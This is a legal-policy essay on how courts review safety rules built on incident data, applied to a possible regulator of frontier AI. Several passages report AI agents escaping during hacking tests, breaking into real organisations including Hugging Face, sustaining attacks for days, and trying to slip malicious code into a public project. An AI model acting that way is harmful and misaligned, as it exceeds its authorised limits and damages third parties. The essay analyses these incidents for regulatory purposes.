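Courts have upheld safety measures that followed failures with few victims or none. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the government wanted the company to notify Cadillac owners about a steering part that could snap. General Motors argued that the part usually broke at parking speed, when there was little danger. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the government should have won without a trial, because the part had failed many times and it was clear without expert testimony that losing steering could be dangerous. Judge Roney cited the case as one in which a remote risk was unreasonable because the remedy was expected to remove it completely.

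In a similar example from aviation, *Airmotive Engineering v. FAA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order to remove certain replacement cylinders from the engines of small aircraft after some had cracked or come apart in use. An engine with one failed cylinder will often keep running at reduced power, so many of these failures are near misses. But the Federal Aviation Administration could examine physical parts, and it was well understood how engine failure can lead to a crash.

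The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant did not damage the reactor core, but it led to a rule for the whole industry and, according to NRC's *Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, fundamentally changed the requirements for US plants. Before there was a rule, a 1976 report recommended better standards, and NRC staff then applied new guidelines plant by plant. When some disputes with owners dragged on, the staff considered a rule that would prevent plants from starting up after 1 November 1980 unless they met minimum requirements.

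Plant owners challenged the final rule in *Connecticut Light and Power Company v. NRC* (1982), arguing among other things that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not justified it technically. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. The fire helped the agency's case because it had exposed the danger of routing cables for backup systems close together, a weakness that other plants might share. Congress had also given the agency wide authority over plants that could not operate without its licence. Nobody has comparable authority over frontier models.

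A rule prompted by incidents can reach too far. After ruptures in California and Michigan in 2010, the federal pipeline regulator required quick-closing valves on new large pipelines, including gathering lines, which collect oil and gas from wells. In *GPA Midstream Association v. Department of Transportation* (2023), the D.C. Circuit struck down the requirement for gathering lines, but not for other pipelines, because the regulator had not addressed its costs and benefits for gathering lines until the final rule, too late for anyone to comment. An AI regulator would run the same risk if it responded to an incident in a hacking test with a rule covering every customer's agent.

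### The argument for a frontier AI rule

Suppose an agency wants to require developers to keep hacking-capable agents off the internet during tests, and its statute requires a finding of catastrophic risk. The agency would have to connect the incidents to a catastrophe in four steps, and a developer's lawyers could challenge each one.

**The incident shows a capability or a failed safeguard.** Logs from the Hugging Face attack would establish that agents can break into a real company and continue the attack for days. A developer would reply that it had switched off the filters it applies to its customers' agents, so the attack is not evidence about its product. That is a good objection to a rule on customer use, but it is a poor objection to a rule on testing because the agents escaped during a test. The agency should match the rule's scope to the conditions of the incident, which FERC failed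 to do.

A developer might also argue that the ordinary reporting system will catch any future problem. The agency has a better answer than FERC had, because two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic learned of the break-ins only by searching its own records.

A single incident could be a fluke. The AI Security Institute's ten bad runs out of 122 suggest that the behavior recurs, but a developer would object that some runs had faulty instructions and that nearly all the bad ones involved one model. The agency should run its own sealed tests, publish the method, and ask a second laboratory to repeat them. It should report results for each model separately and include the runs in which nothing happened.

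An agency that skips a feasible test risks having its rule struck down in court. In the benzene case, OSHA had also banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although studies disagreed about whether skin absorbs it. A lower court struck down the ban partly because an expert had testified that a simple test would settle the question. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the ban on other grounds and left open whether OSHA should have run the test.

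**A stated path leads to severe harm.** This is the weakest step, and each stage of the path needs its own evidence. If the agency writes that an agent "could" reach a hospital or power station and "might" cause deaths, a court may treat those words as it treated the comments FERC collected.

Attacks by people can supply some of the evidence. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to a White House estimate. Bad code in a trusted program can therefore exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in damage, and in AISI's tests an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A developer would answer that the people behind NotPetya built it to destroy data, while the agents were trying to pass a test. The agency would need evidence that an agent might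 do comparable damage by accident or in pursuit of its task. It would find the Act's other threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, even harder to meet, because the 2026 incidents did not come close to causing physical harm.

**The agency can put limits on the uncertainty.** The Tenth Circuit refused to accept a "mere possibility" of injury in the first magnet case, and the Fifth Circuit rejected a cancer risk estimate that ranged from zero to 51 in a million. An honest range for an AI catastrophe would be far wider, as this invented example shows.

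| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance that a test leads to a real break-in | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Break-ins per year | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a break-in causes $1 billion of damage | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected disasters per year | 0.000005 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss per year | $5,000 | $500 million |

If the rule costs $2 million a year, it is well worth the money at the high estimate but not at the low one. More incident reports would not settle whether the rule is worth its cost. They could narrow the range for the break-in rate, where the two estimates differ by a factor of 20, but even if the agency knew that rate exactly, the estimates of what happens after a break-in would still differ by a factor of 5,000.

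The agency might argue that the harm is so severe that even the low estimate should count. Southland Mower gives this argument some support, since the Fifth Circuit said that a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury could be unreasonable. But an argument from severity alone would justify restricting almost anything, because someone can always describe a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Near misses let the agency limit the argument to systems that have already completed several steps on the path to the harm, which excludes most of the dangers that people can only imagine.

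The agency would be safer justifying the rule by ordinary harm. If each break-in costs its victim $100,000 in investigation and repairs, 50 to 1,000 break-ins a year cost $5 million to $100 million. The rule is worth its $2 million cost at both ends of that range, and the agency can present preventing a possible catastrophe as an additional benefit, much as the CPSC treated its unidentified magnet cases in 2022. This works only if the statute lets the agency count ordinary losses, and it would not satisfy a statute that requires a finding of catastrophic risk.

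### Matching the duty to the evidence

Evidence that is too weak to justify a ban can still justify a duty to report. The table compares what an agency would probably have to show for each duty, assuming Congress has authorised it. The precedents were decided under different statutes, so they indicate how courts reason but do not bind a court interpreting a new AI law.

| Duty | What the agency would have to show | Closest precedent | Would incidents like those of 2026 be enough? |
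|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Such events happen, and the agency may not otherwise learn of them | Health checks in cottonseed mills | Very probably |
| Test a model | A more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk | The EPA's chemical test order | Probably, for models with similar abilities |
| Add a safeguard | A real danger, evidence that the safeguard reduces it, and a reasonable cost | Pool slides, the Browns Ferry fire rule | Probably for hacking tests, doubtful for customers' agents |
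| Stop using or selling a model | A significant risk is more likely than not, and milder measures would not be enough | Benzene, the ephedra ban | Probably not |

The cottonseed case supports the lightest duties, such as monitoring and reporting. Dust in cottonseed oil mills has some of the same biological effects as the dust in cotton textile mills, which causes lung disease. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, OSHA had found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower exposure limits for these mills. But medical experts unanimously recommended regular health checks, both to protect unusually sensitive workers and to collect the evidence that OSHA lacked. The D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement for the checks in 1987. An AI regulator could similarly defend a duty to report break-ins and near misses as a way to collect information about a danger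 it could not yet measure.

Testing costs more and can delay a release. The EPA needed a reason to suspect the particular chemical, and an AI regulator would likewise need a reason to suspect the particular model, such as an incident involving an earlier version or a high score on a hacking test. The regulator should also be able to explain what question each test would resolve. An order to test for every conceivable danger would seem to rest on the kind of "hunch" that Wald ruled out.

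The slide case shows that an agency requiring a safeguard has to test the remedy as well as the hazard. If independent testers confirmed OpenAI's preliminary results for its standard instructions and software, the agency would have the kind of proof that the CPSC lacked for its signs and chain. It would also have to check whether the safeguard creates new dangers, as the CPSC should have done more carefully when it recommended deep water. For example, a filter that blocks all hacking requests could stop a hospital's security staff from finding flaws in their own network.

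Evidence that safeguards work makes a ban harder to defend. If filters and a sealed test environment would have prevented the break-ins, a developer can argue that the agency should require those safeguards and leave the model on the market. The ephedra ban is a weak precedent for the agency, because frontier models are far more useful than the supplement was. A ban would be much easier to justify if tests showed that a model kept getting past its safeguards and that nobody knew how to prevent it.

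A temporary suspension might need less evidence than a permanent ban, but under the FRONTIER Act the government would also have to find that the catastrophic risk was "imminent". An agent still loose in other companies' systems might qualify if it could reach something important enough. An attack that ended weeks ago, by a model its developer has since withdrawn, almost certainly would not. Stevens pointed out in the benzene case that Congress had refused to let the Secretary of Labor shut down plants on his own authority over an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce much the same power over AI models, and judges would probably want to see that the danger was real and close before upholding an order.

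Near misses can still lead to stronger measures later. In the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court plurality suggested that OSHA could set an exposure limit based on imperfect evidence and require medical monitoring of workers exposed to levels below it, to learn whether the limit should be lower. Similarly, an AI regulator could begin with incident reports and tests, require a safeguard where they reveal a repeated failure, and keep collecting data on whether the safeguard works. If it doesn't, the agency could show a court a record of actual failures and rely less on prediction.

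## Disclosing the reports and answering objections

A court can strike down a rule that rests on good evidence if the agency kept that evidence from the public. Commenters cannot point out a duplicate, a wrong date or a misidentified product in a report they have never seen. In 2023, a court struck down a Consumer Product Safety Commission rule on window blinds partly because the agency had withheld evidence.

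### The 209 incidents behind the cord rule

Young children can strangle themselves on the cords that raise and lower blinds. By 2018 an industry standard had removed dangerous cords from stock blinds, which factories make before anyone orders them, but not from custom blinds. In November 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) applied much the same requirement to custom blinds. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Pan (2023) explained why the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside.

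The CPSC compiled a file of 209 deaths and near-strangulations from 2009 to 2021, all involving children aged eight or under. Its sources were newspaper cuttings, complaints, death certificates, medical examiners, hospitals and its own investigations. In 123 cases, it could not tell whether the window blind was stock or custom. It used the file to estimate how many injuries the rule would prevent, and put the benefit at about $23 million.

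The CPSC did not publish the incident reports during the rulemaking. The manufacturers' association filed several freedom-of-information requests and received about a third of the reports, heavily redacted. The CPSC handed over an undated spreadsheet summarising the incidents only after the association sued.

The CPSC said it was protecting the victims' personal and medical information. The court replied that the agency could have removed the sensitive details and released the rest. The statute the CPSC cited protects trade secrets and information that other laws already make confidential, but not all personal information. The judges also doubted that the spreadsheet would have been enough even if the CPSC had published it in time.

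To win on this point, the association had to show that the secrecy had harmed its case. It did not have to prove that its comments would have changed the CPSC's mind, only that it had "something useful to say" about the data. The comments it had already filed were proof of that:

- It suggested that a spike in injuries in 2009 and 2010 came from Roman shades, for which the industry had since tightened its standard.
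- It argued that anecdotal reports could not show what share of incidents each type of blind caused.
- It pointed out that the data did not give the age of the blinds, so nobody could tell whether the newer designs were still hurting children.

With the reports in hand, the association could have developed all three arguments. The CPSC had ignored them in the final rule.

The court did not dispute the finding that cords were dangerous. It accepted the CPSC's common-sense reasoning that a blind without a cord cannot strangle anyone, and it noted that separate studies supported the agency's view of the industry standard. But the statute also required the CPSC to compare benefits with costs, and the agency's estimate of benefits depended on the undisclosed file.

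The CPSC's estimate of costs had a different fault. The agency took its average prices from a study of two large retailers' online catalogues, which sold almost entirely stock blinds. Custom blinds cost more on average, and some cost as much as $5,000. The agency argued that its high estimate allowed for this, but it had calculated both its low and high estimates from the same low prices. If a rule adds 4% to 10% to the cost of a blind, and the agency assumes an average price of $100 when the true average is $300, it will estimate an increase of $4 to $10 when the correct range is $12 to $30. Even its high estimate will be too low. A regulator would make the same mistake if it used the price of a consumer chatbot subscription to estimate what a rule would cost businesses that run AI agents.

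Pan also listed errors in the CPSC's arithmetic, including a table that gave 54.4% of 134,867 as zero. Most of the errors were minor, but they gave the court another reason to distrust the analysis.

### AI reports that an agency cannot simply publish

AI incident reports will often be harder to release than reports about blinds. Some will be confidential by statute, as California's already are. An exemption from freedom-of-information requests would not by itself let an agency withhold the reports in a rulemaking, because the D.C. Circuit based its blinds ruling on the separate duty to let people comment. The court did not say whether an agency may rely on a report that a statute bars it from disclosing at all. The safest course would be to use such a report as a lead and look for evidence that the agency can release. Congress could avoid the problem by allowing the agency, in any reporting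 law, to publish redacted reports in a rulemaking.

Trade secrets and security flaws need more selective disclosure. A developer's hidden instructions to its model may help competitors, and a working method of attack would help criminals. The agency can usually describe the type of flaw and the affected versions while withholding the attack itself, at least until the developer fixes the flaw.

Users' conversations are also difficult because they can be harder to anonymise than medical records, where deleting the name may be enough to hide the patient. Someone who talks to a chatbot for months may mention a school, an illness and a quarrel with a brother, and a neighbour could recognise them from the combination. Investigators might have to paraphrase whole passages, and a critic could then no longer check what the chatbot had said, which is what the parties would be arguing about.

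An agency may have less to disclose if it relies on someone else's investigation. The D.C. Circuit has said that requiring agencies to obtain and publish the data behind every study they use would be impractical, but that this does not excuse withholding data they already have. An agency could therefore probably cite METR's report on the Hugging Face attack without publishing transcripts it never received. That rule gives officials a reason not to ask for the transcripts, but failing to ask would be a poor way to investigate and would leave the agency unable to answer a developer who said METR had misread them.

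### What a challenger could still not check

An agency that cannot publish full reports has several substitutes, and it can combine them.

| Substitute | What a challenger can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Coded data set, with a row for each incident | Totals, trends and the agency's calculations | Whether the codes match the reports |
| Redacted narratives | Whether most of the account supports the agency's reading | Deleted details, which may be the ones that identify a duplicate or a model version |
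| Summaries | Whether the incidents are relevant to the rule | Whatever the writer left out, including facts that favour the company |
| Access under a protective order | Nearly everything, but only for approved lawyers and experts | The reports themselves, from the public and from the company's own engineers |
| Independent audit | The auditor's method and the error rate it found | Whether the auditor judged each case correctly |

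The earlier example of the AI agent that deleted files shows how much this can matter. The agency had 24 confirmed incidents costing $50,000 each. If the rule costs $1 million a year, at least 20 of those incidents must be genuine for its benefits to cover its cost. Suppose staff wrongly coded five of them as involving version 3. The true benefit is then $950,000, which is less than the rule costs. Readers couldn't detect the error from the coded data set, because the five wrong rows would look like the other 19.

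An auditor who checked five of the 24 reports at random would have a 27% chance of missing all five errors. Checking ten would reduce the chance to about 5%. With so few reports, the auditor should check them all. Sampling makes more sense for thousands of incidents, or for a rule whose benefits far exceed its costs.

Releasing redacted narratives with a coded data set would come closest to what the D.C. Circuit asked for. Releasing only summaries would be risky. Protective orders, under which lawyers and experts promise not to pass on what they read, are familiar from lawsuits, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has used them for companies' confidential data. They have a particular drawback for AI, because the people best able to spot a mistake in a log are often engineers at the developer or its competitors, and the lawyers and experts could not show it to them. A developer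 can consult its own copy of its model's logs, but it has no copy of a customer's complaint or another developer's records.

The CPSC set up a hotline and a central library to inform people about injuries from all-terrain vehicles, and gave manufacturers a chance to object. A supervised reading room could serve a similar purpose for AI transcripts.

### Accuracy before naming a company

An agency that publishes reports may also spread a false accusation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023), a proposal to revise its procedures, describes the protection Congress gave manufacturers. Before the commission discloses information that would let the public identify a manufacturer, it must normally give the company 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information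 is accurate and that releasing it is fair. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that these duties apply even when the commission answers a freedom-of-information request.

The statute exempts disclosures made during a rulemaking, so these duties did not excuse the CPSC's secrecy about the blinds. It also exempts reports in the agency's public database, SaferProducts.gov, which opened in March 2011. Anyone can file a report there, even without first-hand knowledge of the injury, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Manufacturers have a separate right to object that a report is materially inaccurate.

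In *Company Doe v. Tenenbaum* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dealt with one such objection. A local government agency had reported the death of a baby whose mother was carrying him in an Ergobaby carrier while she picked strawberries. The agency attributed the death to "sudden infant death from the infant carrier", although the medical examiner had listed it as unexplained. The company filed five objections, and the CPSC rewrote the report three times.

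Fire department records then showed that rescuers had seen an object in the baby's airway. The CPSC's own expert agreed that the baby had choked, but suggested that the carrier might have kept his mother from noticing. The court called this speculation. The law required a connection between the product and the harm, though not proof that the product caused it, and the baby's presence in the carrier was not enough to establish that connection. After a technician traced a gas leak to a loose pipe, the CPSC had dropped an earlier report blaming a stove for the leak, and it did not explain why it was treating the carrier differently. The judge permanently barred the CPSC from publishing the report on the carrier.

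He had also let the company sue under a false name and kept the whole case secret until he decided it. Three consumer groups, including Public Citizen, appealed against the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the Fourth Circuit held that sealing the case violated the public's First Amendment right of access (opinion attached to the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic's *Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2014). Public Citizen summarised the ruling as holding that injury to a company's reputation is not enough to justify sealing court records. The company later identified itself as Ergobaby, according to Mondaq's *Looking to Litigate in Secret*. The CPSC had abandoned its own appeal, so the order against publishing the report remained in force.

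A report that someone died after months of conversation with a chatbot could raise the same problem. The Maryland ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a database for shoppers. In a rulemaking, an agency could probably keep such a report if it classified the chatbot's role as unknown and left the case out of its main count. The agency should still send the entry to the developer before publishing it, and publish any reply beside it. The CPSC has only 20 business days to publish a database report, and in the carrier case the fire department records surfaced after the CPSC had decided to publish. A rulemaking lasts long enough for an agency to collect such records before publishing.

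### Asking for data that nobody supplies

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) is the most useful precedent for an agency with gaps in its data. In 2017 the FCC repealed two limits on how many broadcasters and newspapers one company could own, and relaxed a third. It concluded the changes were unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. Opponents called its data flawed, and a lower court agreed.

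The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The FCC had admitted the gaps, repeatedly asked for better data, and received no contrary evidence. It had considered two studies from a commenter and interpreted them differently than the commenter did. The Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to carry out their own studies. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holding Emphasizes Importance of Building an Administrative Record* (2021), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to give agencies the data they ask for, because agencies may otherwise proceed without it.

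An AI regulator could use this approach for missing usage figures. Its proposal should ask for specific numbers, such as how many times a month each model version runs with permission to delete files, and state what range it will assume if nobody answers. Developers who don't respond will find it harder to challenge that range in court. The CPSC was in a similar position when nobody answered its request for magnet sales figures.

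But the decision does not excuse an agency from finding an unreasonable risk when its statute requires one, and developers' silence is not evidence of danger. The FCC was removing restrictions, and it had also found that the old rules no longer served competition, local coverage or diversity of viewpoint. The precedent also does not help an agency that ignores an answer it receives, as the CPSC did in the blinds case. A commenter had said that the agency's prices were for cheap, mass-produced products and had supplied much higher figures for custom ones.

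### Objections raised too late

Courts usually ignore objections that nobody raised during the comment period, so that the agency has a chance to correct its mistakes first. Any commenter can generally raise the objection, not just the party that later sues. A developer that knows the agency's list contains duplicates therefore takes a serious risk if it waits until court to point them out.

The Tenth Circuit made an exception for an obvious problem in the first magnet case, and the D.C. Circuit did something similar in the blinds case. The CPSC had given companies 180 days to comply, partly because Canada already had rules on cords. The manufacturers argued in court that the Canadian rules were different. The CPSC said that no commenter had raised this, but the judges considered the argument anyway because the agency's own proposal had discussed how the Canadian rules differed from the industry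 standard.

An agency that withholds data also weakens its own position, because it can hardly fault a company for not challenging a report during the comment period if the company could not read it.

An agency has to give a reasoned answer to every significant objection that commenters raise. At least 401 industry commenters told the CPSC that a 180-day deadline was too short. The Small Business Administration was also worried, and the agency's own staff recommended one or two years. The CPSC relied on a single manufacturer, which said that 180 days was plenty. An agency may side with one commenter against 401, but the CPSC never explained why it found that manufacturer more credible. The court held that the deadline was arbitrary.

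### Federal rules on the quality of information

An executive order of 23 May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), also requires federal agencies to publish, as far as practicable, the data and models behind scientific information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies. It defines scientific information broadly enough to include data and statistical analysis, so a set of AI incident reports would very likely qualify. The order makes exceptions for national security, sensitive personal information and confidential business information, and an AI regulator would probably need all three.

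The order does not prohibit agencies from using unverified reports. It directs them to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, including how reliable and transparent the data are. A deletion recorded in a provider's log would therefore count for more than an anonymous complaint. Agencies must also document their uncertainties and how these affect a model's results. In the file-deletion example, the agency would have to show the range from 24 to 172 incidents and the resulting range of benefits.

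The order could cause more trouble for predictions of catastrophe. It allows agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only when the law requires it or when the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. It criticises the National Marine Fisheries Service for using a worst-case projection of the right whale population that the service thought was very likely wrong, and notes that the D.C. Circuit overturned the resulting decision. A statute about catastrophic risk would make unlikely scenarios pertinent, but the agency would still have to say how unlikely it thought they were.

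Developers cannot sue to enforce the order because it expressly creates no legal rights. Complaints go to a senior official within the agency, who can correct information under the procedures of the Information Quality Act. Congress passed that law in 2000 to make agencies set standards for the information they publish and let affected people ask for corrections. The Fourth Circuit held in 2006 that the law does not give anyone a legal right to have information corrected. A developer could use the procedure to dispute an entry about its model, but it should also submit the same evidence as a comment on the proposed rule, because a court can review how the agency dealt with the comment.

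The head of an agency decides whether the order applies to actions that concern national or homeland security. That could matter for AI, since some bills in Congress would give powers to the Department of Homeland Security or the National Security Agency. Waiving the order would not by itself exempt either agency from the Administrative Procedure Act.
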